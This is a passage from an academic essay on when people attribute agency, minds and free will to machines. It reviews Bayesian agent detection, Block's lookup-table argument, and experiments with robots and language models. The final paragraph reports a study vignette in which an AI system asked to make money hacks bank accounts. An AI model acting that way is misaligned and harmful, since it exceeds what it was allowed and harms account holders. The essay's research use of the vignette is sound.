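The result also depends on which rival explanations she considered. Suppose one of the nine parts she gave to devices belongs to a cart with a fixed route and a rule for obstacles, such as "when blocked, turn right, and rejoin the route as soon as possible". This cart would have made the three detours just as reliably as a goal-seeker. The weights are then 512 for the goal-seeker, 512 for the cart with the rule and 8 for the cart without it, so her odds for "agent" are 512 to 520, slightly worse than even, although the cart behaved exactly as before. More detours of this kind would hardly help. She would do better to move the packing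 station, let the cart detect the change, and see whether it goes to the new place or the old one.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a simulated triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. The device hypotheses were rules that chose each move from the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. There are 24 combinations of last move and cell contents, and four possible moves, which allows about 280 trillion different rules, not counting rules that involve randomness. The table gives the odds implied by the reported likelihoods if agent and device are equally likely at the start.

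| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | About 300 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then another (agents may switch goals) | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
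| The same path (agents may not switch goals) | Device | About 1 trillion to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is better evidence of agency than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and simple rules do not easily lead to it. One limit of the method is that it ranks agent hypotheses against device hypotheses without testing whether either kind predicts well. Both kinds predicted the random moves badly, though the device hypotheses did slightly better.

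In the last two rows, the same path counts as overwhelming evidence for an agent or for a device, depending on whether the agent hypotheses include agents that change their minds. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall also came out as a device. The permitted goals did not include avoiding walls, which is the obvious explanation if the triangle is an agent, but adding that goal might not have made much difference. Most moves in open space avoid walls, so the goal would not predict the particular path, whereas the turning rule does.

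Widening the set of device hypotheses can blur the distinction between agents and devices. If every possible computer program counts as a device, then one of the devices is a program that works out the best route to the balloon and takes it. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then adds at most a fixed amount to the length of the description, so the device hypotheses can never become much less probable than the agent hypotheses. To limit this, they suggest also penalising hypotheses that take a long time to compute. They accept that the final probability is subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge. But once she has stated her hypotheses and their initial weights, the probability follows by arithmetic, and others can check the calculation or object to her assumptions.

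Because the method looks only at behaviour, it can favour describing a system as an agent even when the system does no planning. Orseau and colleagues discuss the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go program. The network can play well by mapping each position directly to a move, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

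### A machine with nothing inside that reasons

The AlphaGo network at least computes its move from the position, whereas the machine Block describes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) only looks up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation two people could type in an hour in which everything one side says is sensible. To keep that side consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would converse for an hour as well as Aunt Bertha could.

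Block argues against the idea that being intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason, is being able to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He also extends his argument to action. An intelligent being could have senses that deliver only finitely many different signals in a given time, as a film camera delivers pictures made of dots. Programmers could in principle list a sensible movement for every possible sequence of signals, then build a robot that looks up what to do and acts as intelligently as a person in every situation.

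An observer could predict this robot reliably and in great detail by crediting it with Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires, so it meets Dennett's 1981 definition. It would probably also pass the Bayesian test. One version of that method gives longer hypotheses less initial weight, so a hypothesis that listed every stored response would get almost none, and an observer who saw only the behaviour would be confident that the robot was an agent. She would be right if agency consists in being predictable in this way, even though nothing in the robot works out what to do. If predictability is only evidence of agency, her conclusion was reasonable, but she should change her mind when she sees the table of stored responses.

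An obvious reply to Block is that nobody could build such a machine. He estimates that an hour's conversation would require about 10<sup>1500</sup> stored strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a definition of intelligence has to hold for every possible case, including those that physics rules out. That is a fair objection to a definition, but it does not weaken the inference from rich behaviour to reasoning in machines that could exist. Dennett observes that adding ten percent more inputs to a system tends to multiply its internal complexity many times, so a finite brain that copes with an open-ended world must represent it in some compact and general way.

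Dennett commented on an early version of the paper in 1978 and proposed adding this point to the definition of intelligence, which would become the capacity to respond sensibly by means that avert the explosion in the resources required. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the definition now mentions how the system produces its behaviour. He adds that "avert" could mean either postpone or avoid altogether. If postponing the explosion is enough, a version of the table that uses fewer resources might qualify, but if a system has to avoid it altogether, human beings might not, since our own minds may only postpone it.

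Block also describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in her body. This need not involve any such explosion, but he doubts that the computer would be thinking. He admits that his argument here is incomplete, and the example is less persuasive than the table because the simulation would at least reproduce, step by step, the organisation of someone who does reason.

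Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, denies that the machine behaves like an intelligent being. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows what it lacks, so we do not need to appeal to its internal processes. Two possible differences are that the machine cannot discuss news that broke after its programmers finished, and that it has nothing to say once the hour is over. Block answers that an intelligent castaway would not know the news either, and that people also stop talking eventually, because they die. For any test of fixed length, the programmers could have made the table long enough.

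A defender of Dennett could instead agree that there is an agent behind the conversation, namely the programmers. Block similarly says that if the machine produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But he also claims that an identical machine that came about by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. Treating that machine as Aunt Bertha would still yield correct predictions, but only by coincidence, because there would be no Aunt Bertha and no programmers for the predictions to be about.

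This suggests that the defender should require more than prediction and count a system as an agent if its goals are the best explanation of its behaviour given all the evidence, including evidence about how it works internally. The table machine then does not qualify, because the stored strings explain each reply and its supposed goals add nothing to the explanation. But the defender must now accept Block's main point, that two systems could behave alike even though only one of them is an agent. The staff would also have to check their explanation of the purchasing program against its code and records. If they found only the rule "cancel after three late deliveries", they should give up the claim that the program was pursuing a goal, even if that claim had predicted every cancellation so far.

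## When people explain a machine by its mind and when by its program

On Dennett's account, it makes sense to treat a system as an agent when doing so predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives. The earliest well-known evidence on whether ordinary people follow this rule comes from Heider and Simmel, who in 1944 showed viewers a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. *The Thought Experiments are Rigged* (Adleberg, 2013) reports that 34 viewers wrote down what happened, and 33 of them described the shapes as agents. The other viewer described the film in geometric terms and called the shapes "it", but near the end called one triangle "he".

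*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) quotes Heider's later explanation that the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items" to someone who sees only movements, but gains a unified structure once the viewer sees motives. This is close to Dennett's idea that the intentional stance picks out a pattern. Viewers do not usually attribute mental states to shapes that move in a straight line at a constant speed, presumably because a single push would explain the path. But nobody had to predict anything in Heider and Simmel's study, and the viewers knew they were watching a cartoon. Experiments with devices address the question more directly.

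### Unpredictable devices

Waytz and colleagues proposed that people attribute minds partly because of effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control their surroundings. People know a lot about human minds, so thinking of a strange device as having one might make it seem easier to deal with. If so, people should attribute more mind to devices they find hard to predict.

A survey of students fitted this idea. The more often their computers malfunctioned, the more the students said the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of .52 among 49 students) or behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (.34 among 63 others). However, students who know little about computers may have more trouble with them and know fewer technical explanations for it.

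The next study therefore varied the descriptions of the same devices. Thirty-two people read descriptions of 30 gadgets, such as Clocky, an alarm clock that resembles a furry animal. In one version, the owner can program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of her when she presses snooze. In the other, she cannot tell which of the two it will do. Participants were told to answer literally and rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. Participants found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they did not rate them higher simply because they liked them more. But the two versions of Clocky also differ in who decides what it does. The owner chooses for the programmable clock, whereas one that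 "either runs away or jumps" might seem to choose for itself.

In another study, 55 museum visitors put ten yes-or-no questions to what they thought was the operating system of a robot called Asimo, but the answers came in random order. Some visitors got five yeses and five noes, others got eight yeses, and the rest got eight noes. On a scale from 1 to 5, attribution of mind averaged 1.87 for the even split, 1.57 for mostly yes and 1.26 for mostly no. The average for the even split was reliably higher than for the other two conditions combined, but not reliably higher than for mostly yes alone.

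Waytz and colleagues tested more directly whether wanting to predict a robot leads people to attribute mind to it. They kept the robot's behaviour the same and changed the observers' incentives. Sixty-three people watched videos that ended just before the robot finished an action, for instance after a person had struck it. Half had to predict what it would do next and earned a dollar for each correct answer. They attributed more mind to the robot than the others did (2.20 against 1.65 out of 7, *d* = .56). They also rated it slightly higher on qualities such as usefulness and strength, and the analysis did not show that the incentive raised the ratings of mind more than these. Some of the effect may therefore reflect a better opinion of the robot in general.

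In one study, 42 people watched a puppy, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes. They had to describe two of these in human terms and the other two as objectively as a behaviourist would. They felt better able to understand and predict the things they had described in human terms, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The study did not test whether their predictions actually improved.

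Dennett recommends the intentional stance because it works, but it could not have worked on Asimo, whose answers were random. No assumption about the robot's beliefs would have helped a visitor guess the next answer. Visitors still attributed the most mind to it when its answers were evenly split. People seem to turn to a mental explanation when they want a prediction and have no better way to make one, before they know whether the explanation will succeed. However, every average was below the midpoint of its scale, so unpredictability moved most participants from firmly denying that a device had a mind to denying it a little less firmly.

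Waytz and colleagues also scanned the brains of 23 volunteers as they rated gadgets. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a part of the medial prefrontal cortex that is also active when people think about other people's minds. The researchers took this as a sign that "a mind of its own" may be more than a metaphor, but they acknowledge that the same region also responds to rewards and prediction errors. The review *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes another imaging study, in which people interacted with a human, a robot and a computer program, and only the human engaged the areas associated with thinking about minds. Both results could be correct, since an unpredictable gadget might engage those areas more than a predictable one but still much less than a person.

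### Choosing between two descriptions

The ratings in these studies show how much mind people attribute, but not whether they prefer a mental explanation to a mechanical one. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) measured this preference in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* They showed 106 Italian adults 34 short photo stories about iCub, a childlike humanoid robot. Below each story was a slider between two sentences, one explaining iCub's behaviour by something like curiosity or a desire and the other by something like calibration or a malfunction. Scores ran from 0 for a wholly mechanical explanation to 100 for a wholly mental one.

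The average score was 40.73, a modest preference for mechanical explanations. An average of zero would require every participant to choose the mechanical extreme every time, so the spread of the scores is more informative than the significant difference from zero that the researchers stress. The averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78, although the robot was the same throughout, and answers clustered towards the two ends of the slider. Among the 89 participants who had no experience of robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones.

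The presence of people in the story may have affected the scores. In the published scores, the 13 stories that show iCub with one or more people average about 50, and the other 21 about 35. Marchesi and colleagues concluded that the number of people in the scene did not matter, but they tested whether such stories shared a pattern of correlations, not whether their averages differed. The stories also varied in other ways, so the difference in averages is only suggestive.

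One drawback of the slider is that it treats the two kinds of explanation as opposites. *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, which uses a similar scale, acknowledges that this is only an assumption. Someone who thinks that iCub looked at the ball because its program gave it the goal of finding the ball has no good place to put the slider, since the middle would also suit someone who has no idea. Marchesi and colleagues also could not use the slider to compare iCub with a human. When they tried, participants found it strange to explain a person's behaviour by something like the calibration of motors, and the person in the photographs struck them as robotic.

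### Explanations in people's own words

It is easier to compare how people explain robots and humans if participants supply their own explanations. *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (De Graaf and Malle, 2019) makes this comparison. Such comparisons rely on Malle's theory of how people explain behaviour, which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises. A reason explanation cites what the agent believed, wanted or valued when it formed its intention. A causal-history explanation cites background factors that led to those reasons. For unintentional behaviour, people cite a mere cause.

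Suppose the staff are explaining why the purchasing program dropped the supplier. "It wanted to keep the line running" gives a reason. "Its developers trained it on data from a year of shortages" gives the history behind a reason. If the program had cancelled the contract because of a corrupted file, "the file was corrupted" would give a mere cause. People can also give a reason without using a mental verb. An employee who says "because the parts were always late" may be giving the program's reason, which assumes that it had registered the delays. Explanations can therefore show that speakers attribute mental states to a program even when they don't say so.

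In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf cite the comparison as evidence that people spontaneously use the same explanatory tools for robots as for humans. Marchesi and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this. Participants judged explanations of a person or a humanoid robot doing the same thing, such as baking a fantastic cake or burning one. They explained the behaviour of both the person and the robot in terms of mental causes, but were less confident in their ratings of the robot.

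In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), the human-like explanations that people expected of robots mostly cited perception, desire and thinking. Very few cited feeling or choice. The rarity of feeling fits the earlier finding that people grant machines beliefs more readily than emotions. It is harder to interpret why so few explanations cited choice, since people rarely need to mention that someone chose to act when they have already given her reason.

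People can also attribute mental abilities to a robot that it probably lacks. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a man or woman tries to deceive a robot called Pepper by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looks away. Nineteen percent explained Pepper's behaviour by its belief that the human was deceiving it. The researchers think such robots are not equipped to form beliefs about someone else's mind.

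### When the mechanism is in view

If people attribute minds because they lack a mechanistic explanation, then supplying one might make them less likely to do so. Adleberg argues that it does, because people who have such an explanation no longer need an agent to make sense of what happens. In Adleberg's sense, a mechanistic explanation accounts for a system's behaviour by the causal roles of its physical parts.

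Part of the evidence comes from an experiment by Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran (2007) on judgements about humans. Participants read stories that explained a character's decisions in terms of either neuroscience or thoughts, desires and plans. Those who read the neuroscientific version were significantly less likely to say that the character had free will and was morally responsible. One participant explained that "it wasn't you, it was the chemical reaction that did it".

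Adleberg also cites brain scans by Anthony Jack and colleagues, taken while people reasoned about either mental states or physical objects. In one of the physical tasks, they had to work out where a flare would land if someone fired it upwards from a moving snowmobile and then braked. Reasoning about mental states increased activity in one network of brain regions and reduced it in another, and reasoning about objects did the opposite. This may mean that people find it hard to do both at once. But the two kinds of task had different subjects, so the results do not rule out that a person can think of one robot in both ways, or switch between them.

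Adleberg's main target is a kind of thought experiment in the philosophy of mind, such as Leibniz's mill. Leibniz asked readers to imagine a thinking body enlarged until they could walk around inside it, as in a mill. They would find only parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. Adleberg replies that the intuition this prompts depends on how Leibniz describes the body. The same body seen from outside, talking to its friends, would seem conscious, and it cannot lose consciousness because someone describes its parts. Intuitions that depend on the description are therefore poor evidence about whether a system is conscious.

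This is a fair objection to Leibniz, because every human body has parts that push one another, so learning this about a particular body tells us nothing new. But some mechanical descriptions are relevant. Someone who learns that Block's conversation machine only looks up stored replies has good reason to doubt that it thinks. So when a mechanical description lowers people's judgements of a system, they may be reacting to what it reveals about that system in particular. Experimenters therefore have to check whether the description contains anything that would be false of an agent.

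### Language models as machines, tools or companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, tested both kinds of influence using systems that people now use. In November 2024 they assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The videos followed Dennett's stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, and another presented them as tools and explained what tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with agency and intentions. Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, using a scale from 1 to 7.

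The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose from 4.47 to 5.00 for cognitive capacities and from 1.62 to 2.15 for what the researchers call emotional capacities, but stayed at about 1.1 for bodily ones. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers did more than repeat what they had heard. The label "emotional" is loose, because this group also includes intentions, beliefs and free will. Participants mostly denied that language models have these or feelings, but readily agreed that they reason and know things.

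The machine video did not lower the ratings. Participants who watched no video gave an average rating of 2.44, and the reported figures imply an average of about 2.4 for the machine and tool groups together. The emotional ratings were already too low to fall much, but the cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall. In a follow-up with 604 participants in August 2025, which used ten of the capacities, again only the companion video changed the ratings.

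The machine video did affect how people used a model's answers. In the follow-up, participants answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious model that gave some self-contradictory answers. Viewers of the machine video accepted 57 percent of those answers, compared with 62 percent across all participants. They were apparently more alert to the model's mistakes, even though they attributed as much mind to it as people who had watched no video.

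### A competing explanation or a belief about programs

Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran found that a mechanical account lowered judgements of free will and responsibility, while Chen and colleagues found that it did not lower the average rating across 40 capacities. These measures are only loosely related. The first experiment was also about humans, while the second was about chatbots. People normally explain human decisions by reasons, so an account of neurons gives them a rival explanation. They already know that a chatbot is a program, so a video about how it works may add detail without changing the kind of explanation they have in mind.

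When a mechanical account lowers the judgement even though the behaviour stays the same, there are at least two possible reasons. People might be using whichever explanation is most salient, or they might infer that if neurons or code produce a decision, the agent has nothing left to choose. The participant who blamed the chemical reaction seems to have made this inference, but one remark is weak evidence about the other participants.

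Chen and colleagues' results do not settle the matter. If salience alone counted, five minutes on how language models work should have lowered the ratings that followed. The ratings did not fall, which fits better with the idea that people had already decided what programs can do. But the companion video raised the ratings without showing that language models can do anything new. It may have made a mental explanation more salient, or viewers may have accepted its portrayal of the models as having agency.

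Adleberg proposes an experiment that could tell the two apart. Everyone would read the same description of a mechanism, but some would see pictures of its inner workings and others would see it from outside, dealing with people. With the purchasing program, all the staff could read an explanation of how its code works. Half would then read a log of its calculations and half its correspondence with suppliers. If salience matters, the second half should be more willing to say that the program chose to cancel the contract. If the staff are reasoning from what they know about the code, the two halves should agree.

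The answer would affect how much philosophers can learn from such judgements. If a few pictures can reverse them, they show little about what people think a decision requires. But if people infer them from the code, they hold a definite view that a program's workings leave no room for choice, and List's argument that a low-level mechanism does not by itself rule out agency applies to that view.

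## What judgements of free will in machines depend on

In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd (2014) asked people to imagine a future with machines that look, talk and act just like human beings. One of them, Sal, is sitting in a coffee shop when a man leaves without his wallet. Some participants read that Sal returned the wallet, and others that he stole it. Shepherd also varied the description of the machines' inner lives. In one version, the machines feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate about what to do. In the other, they do none of these things, so they feel no pain even when they say "Ouch!"

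The 179 participants rated how much they agreed that Sal acted of his own free will, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 4.98 for the conscious Sal and 2.97 for the non-conscious one, so people tended to agree that the first acted freely and disagree that the second did. The difference is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of experiment. The ratings did not depend on whether Sal stole the wallet or returned it. Ratings of whether he decided to do it, was in control and deserved blame or praise followed the same pattern.

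Both versions of Sal behave identically, which suggests that people do not use "free will" just to mean intelligence. But the non-conscious Sal lacks four things, including conscious deliberation, so some participants may have concluded that he does not deliberate at all, which would make him less intelligent and perhaps unable to choose. Of the 94 people who read about the non-conscious Sal, 26 rejected the story's premise, disagreeing that it makes sense to suppose he could lack consciousness and still behave just like a human being.

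Shepherd's other two experiments concern a man called Jim, who loses $100 at darts and punches the winner. In one, Jim has no conscious control over his left hand, which sometimes unbuttons his shirt while his right hand is buttoning it. Average free will ratings were above 5 when he threw the punch with his right hand and below 3 when he used his left. Jim is conscious in both cases, so participants must have considered whether he consciously controlled the punch, not only whether he was conscious. By the same reasoning, people might deny free will to a machine that had feelings and conscious thoughts if these did not influence what it did.

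In the remaining experiment, Jim has a kind of blindsight and punches Larry without consciously seeing him. The free will ratings still averaged about 4.2, but 40 of the 99 people who read this version said that Jim was aware he was punching Larry. People apparently find it hard to leave awareness out of a story about a person, which is one reason to run such experiments with robots.

### A smaller effect of consciousness

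Nahmias and colleagues built on the story of Sal to find out which part of consciousness affects judgements of free will. In their first study, 324 students read about robots or humans doing the same ordinary things. Taylor gets a hand slammed in a car door, yells and guards the hand. Ryan stands in a supermarket aisle holding two boxes of cereal and finally puts one back. Participants had to judge for themselves whether the robots were conscious. They then rated the robots or humans on seven scales. The free will scale combined eight statements, including that the robots can make choices, can do otherwise and control their actions.

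The second study, with 278 students, replaced these scenes with a description of the robots as either conscious or only seeming conscious. The table gives the approximate size of the differences in both studies, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), calculated from the test results.

| Scale | Difference between humans and robots (first study) | Difference between conscious and non-conscious robots (second study) |
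|---|---|---|
| Free will | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| Moral responsibility | 1.2 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Basic emotions, such as fear | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| Social emotions, such as guilt | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| Sensations, such as smell | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| Reasoning and reflection | 1.7 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Understanding minds | 1.2 | 0.19 (not significant) |

In the first study, students attributed much less free will to robots than to humans who behaved in the same way. But they also thought the robots were worse at everything else, including reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison which perceived shortcomings led them to attribute less free will to the robots. The robots' average ratings were near the midpoint, which suggests that many students were unsure.

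Students who said that the robots had conscious experiences attributed more free will to them than students who said that the robots did not. But these students rated the robots higher on all seven scales, so they may have been more generous to robots in general. The second study avoids this problem through random assignment.

In that study, the rise of about a third of a point in free will ratings only just reached statistical significance (*F* = 3.89, *p* = .05), with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.6 of a point. If the true effect is this small, a repetition with 278 participants would have only about an even chance of detecting it. The description had no reliable effect on ratings of moral responsibility, whereas in Shepherd's experiment these rose along with free will ratings.

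Participants' ratings of the robots' ability to reason hardly changed either. If the small rise in free will ratings is real, people can attribute more free will to a machine without thinking that it reasons better. This is more direct evidence against the intelligence hypothesis than the story of Sal provides, because Nahmias and colleagues measured how well participants thought the robots could reason.

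In a mediation analysis by Nahmias and colleagues, attributed emotions accounted for the rise in attributed free will. They take this as support for their view that free agents must be able to care about what happens. But the analysis included only capacities whose ratings the description had reliably changed, which excluded the scale for understanding minds. That scale contained the statement that the robots are aware of their own thoughts, so the analysis did not test whether attributed self-awareness predicts attributed free will better than attributed emotion does.

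Both studies also varied how the robots got their abilities. Some robots learned from experience, for example by picking up languages from the people they met, while others had all the information they needed from the start and could speak any language. How the robots got their abilities made no discernible difference to any of the seven ratings. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that participants may think of all robots as fully programmed and that a few sentences are not enough to change that belief.

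The comparison does not show that intelligence is irrelevant, because both kinds of robot behaved just like humans. The stories varied the source of the robots' competence but kept its level roughly the same. The second study was also too imprecise to rule out an effect of learning as large as the one it found for consciousness. All the participants were students at one American university, so other adults might respond differently.

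### Why the two experiments disagree

Consciousness made about six times as much difference to judgements of Sal as it did in the second student study. One possible reason is that the students did not fully believe what they read. They were told that the conscious robots see colours and feel pain, yet this raised ratings of the robots' sensations by less than one point out of seven. Shepherd reminded participants of Sal's description by calling Sal "conscious" or "nonconscious" again in the wallet story. He also asked about a single act, whereas the students' free will scale included statements about whether the robots or their programmers were in control.

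The difference in judgements of Sal may also arise because Shepherd's description included conscious deliberation, while Nahmias and colleagues left it out of theirs. This possibility matters more for what the experiments show. If the missing deliberation explains most of the difference, participants denied Sal free will largely because they thought he could not weigh his options, and experience as such has only a small effect, like the one in the student study. An experiment could test this by adding or removing the sentence about deliberation while keeping everything else the same.

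Nahmias and colleagues also included a third kind of robot, whose consciousness has no influence on its behaviour. Given the example of Jim's left hand, we would expect people not to attribute free will to such a robot. But participants responded much as they did to the ordinary conscious robots, and the researchers left this condition out of their analysis. They suspect that they had not conveyed the idea successfully, so the result is only weak evidence against the importance of conscious control.

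### The capacity to choose

Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle (2014) asked whether people think free will requires a soul. Brown University's account of the research describes two experiments. In the first, 197 online volunteers each read about one of five agents who broke rules, rated how much blame the agent deserved, and then judged what it was capable of. The agents were an ordinary human, a human who cannot use his thoughts to control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, and an advanced robot.

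The second experiment, with 124 new volunteers, used four agents to cover every combination of having or lacking a soul and being able or unable to choose. The ordinary human had both, the robot had neither, the human without control had only a soul, and the cyborg had only the ability to choose. The volunteers generally said that both humans had a soul, but that only the ordinary one had free will. They attributed free will to the cyborg while generally denying that it had a soul. The ordinary human and the cyborg also received the most blame.

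Monroe reports in *Free will without metaphysics*, published in In-Mind, that judgements of an agent's capacity to choose accounted for 41 percent of the variation in judgements of free will and 52 percent of the variation in blame. Having a soul or being an uncaused cause accounted for 7 percent of the variation in judgements of free will and none of the variation in blame.

Participants denied that the human who cannot control his actions had free will, although they presumably took him to be awake and to have ordinary feelings. If they did, people do not regard consciousness as enough for free will.

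The experiments are less informative about whether a machine could have free will without being conscious. The cyborg can choose, but it has a human brain, so participants probably assumed it was conscious. The robot in the second experiment cannot choose. None of the four agents in that experiment is clearly able to choose but not conscious, which is the case where the consciousness hypothesis and a hypothesis based on choice would disagree.

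Most people explain free will in terms of choice, so asking them whether an agent can choose and whether it has free will may be asking nearly the same question twice. This would explain the strong correlation between the answers, but not what makes people think that a machine can choose.

Flanagan and Kushnir (2022), in *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will*, conclude from earlier studies that adults generally do not attribute free will to robots. In one of these studies, Flanagan and colleagues told adults and children aged five to seven about a robot programmed to play science games and a child who likes playing them. When the science game was broken, the children expected the robot to play something else, but the adults did not. When playing it would make someone cry, the adults expected the human child to switch games but not the robot, while the children were evenly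 divided about the robot.

These adults seem to have thought that a robot does what it is programmed to do whatever the circumstances, which would leave it with no choices to make. That would also explain why it made no difference to the students whether a robot had learned its abilities. But the story contrasted the robot's programming with the child's liking for the games, so it may have encouraged the adults to think this way.

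*Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?* (Aníbal Astobiza, 2023) adds only weak evidence that people deny free will to machines. Twenty-five people in Spain answered yes or no to whether an autonomous car "acted freely", and attributed free will to it less often than to the man in the driving seat. The sample is tiny, and the question is ambiguous because "acted freely" could also mean that nothing was in the car's way.

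### What people mean by "conscious"

Shepherd, like Nahmias and colleagues, describes consciousness mainly in terms of experience, but participants may understand the word differently. Sytsma and Snater (2021) argue in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will* that people ordinarily use "conscious" to mean awake, aware and in control. A participant who reads that Sal is not conscious might then picture something like a sleepwalker, and deny that Sal acts freely because he seems to lack awareness and control. The participant could give this answer without having any view about whether phenomenal consciousness is necessary for free will.

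Sytsma and Snater surveyed 886 people from more than 100 countries to find out which capacities people associate with free will. Participants imagined that scientists had scanned them and made a duplicate. Some imagined an android whose computer simulates their brain, and others a molecule-by-molecule copy of their body. Participants then rated their agreement with 25 statements about the duplicate from 1 to 7. The researchers used cluster analysis to group the statements by how similarly people answered them.

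In all four main analyses in the *Supplemental Materials*, free will was grouped with being conscious, self-conscious and aware of oneself, while having emotions was in a different group with having moods. The pattern held when Sytsma and Snater included only participants who passed a strict attention test. In one of the four analyses, the group containing free will was closest to the one containing emotions, which gives Nahmias and colleagues some support. Overall, though, the survey links free will more closely to self-awareness than to feeling.

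On average, the survey's participants rated the android 5.36 for being intelligent and 4.93 for making choices, but only 4.35 for having free will. This is evidence against the intelligence hypothesis, because people who used "free will" as another word for intelligence should have attributed both about equally. Some participants evidently thought that the android would be intelligent, or even that it would make choices, but were unwilling to say that it had free will.

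Its results on the soul largely agree with those of Monroe, Dillon and Malle. Participants who imagined a molecular copy were told that the scientists could not duplicate a soul, if people have one. They still rated the copy's free will at 4.62, which was above the neutral point and not reliably different from the rating for the android. More religious participants attributed somewhat less free will to the android, but the correlation was small (−.18).

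The survey did not vary these capacities separately. Free will and self-awareness may go together in the ratings because people infer one from the other, or because they hesitate to attribute either to a copy of a person.

### Testing for a stand-in

Both robot experiments suggest that judgements of free will change when a machine's consciousness changes, as they should if free will were a stand-in for consciousness. But if it were, nothing else should affect these judgements, and other factors do. People denied free will to a human who could not control his actions, although he was presumably conscious. Jim's character also mattered. Participants thought he had punched Larry more freely when he was a violent man with "KILL" tattooed on his fist than when he was a peace-loving man who taught conflict resolution, whichever hand he used. Nahmias and colleagues themselves expect people to attribute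 less free will to humans whose reasoning is severely impaired.

It is less clear whether people use judgements of free will and consciousness for the same purposes. In most of Sytsma and Snater's main analyses, the statement that the duplicate deserves human rights fell into the same group as free will and consciousness, so people may use both judgements when they think about how to treat the duplicate. But describing robots as conscious raised judgements of free will without reliably raising judgements of responsibility.

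When the violent Jim punched Larry with the hand he could not control, participants tended to blame him (4.23 out of 6) but deny that he had acted of his own free will (2.91). Shepherd suspects that they disliked Jim and wanted to blame him. If so, ratings of blame are not a reliable substitute for ratings of free will.

The intelligence hypothesis has less support. None of these experiments varied a machine's intelligence while keeping its other capacities the same, so they do not show whether judgements of free will change with intelligence. They provide some evidence that these judgements change when intelligence stays the same. Whether Sal was conscious made a large difference to judgements of his free will, although his behaviour did not change, and the students attributed slightly more free will to conscious robots without rating their reasoning reliably higher. Both results count against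 the hypothesis, though the first is open to the objection about deliberation and the second is borderline.

Feeling is plausibly part of what people look for, but the evidence for it is weaker. Emotions have more support in the mediation analysis and self-awareness has more in the cluster analysis, but neither method can establish a cause. The capacity to choose has the strongest connection with free will, but it is probably part of what people mean by the term rather than a separate concept that the term stands in for.

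Consciousness could matter because people think that choosing requires it. Participants tended to deny that the non-conscious Sal had even decided to take the wallet, although he walked over and took it just as the conscious Sal did. They may have reasoned that a machine without consciousness only carries out a process, that this isn't choosing, and that free will requires choice. Or they may have concluded first that he was not free and then rated the other statements to match. Only the first explanation predicts that people will attribute free will to a non-conscious machine if they accept that it really chooses.

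### The missing experiment

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that varies a machine's intelligence and consciousness separately to see how each affects judgements of its free will. Three recent papers come close. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish attributions of experience and intelligence, but relate them to trust. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) includes an experiment on how an assistant's autonomy affects perceptions of its mind. Free will may belong under either autonomy or sentience, since people in a pilot study listed it under both. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) measures how far mock jurors think generative AI can plan, control itself and feel pain or pleasure.

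*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a study of blame in which 50 participants read that a user had asked an AI system to make money and that it did so by hacking bank accounts. On average, they blamed the AI (78.4) much more than the user (45). When they explained their answers, 20 percent mentioned autonomy and 6 percent mentioned capability. This hints that autonomy matters more than capability when people blame a machine, but people can evidently blame an agent without thinking that it acted freely.

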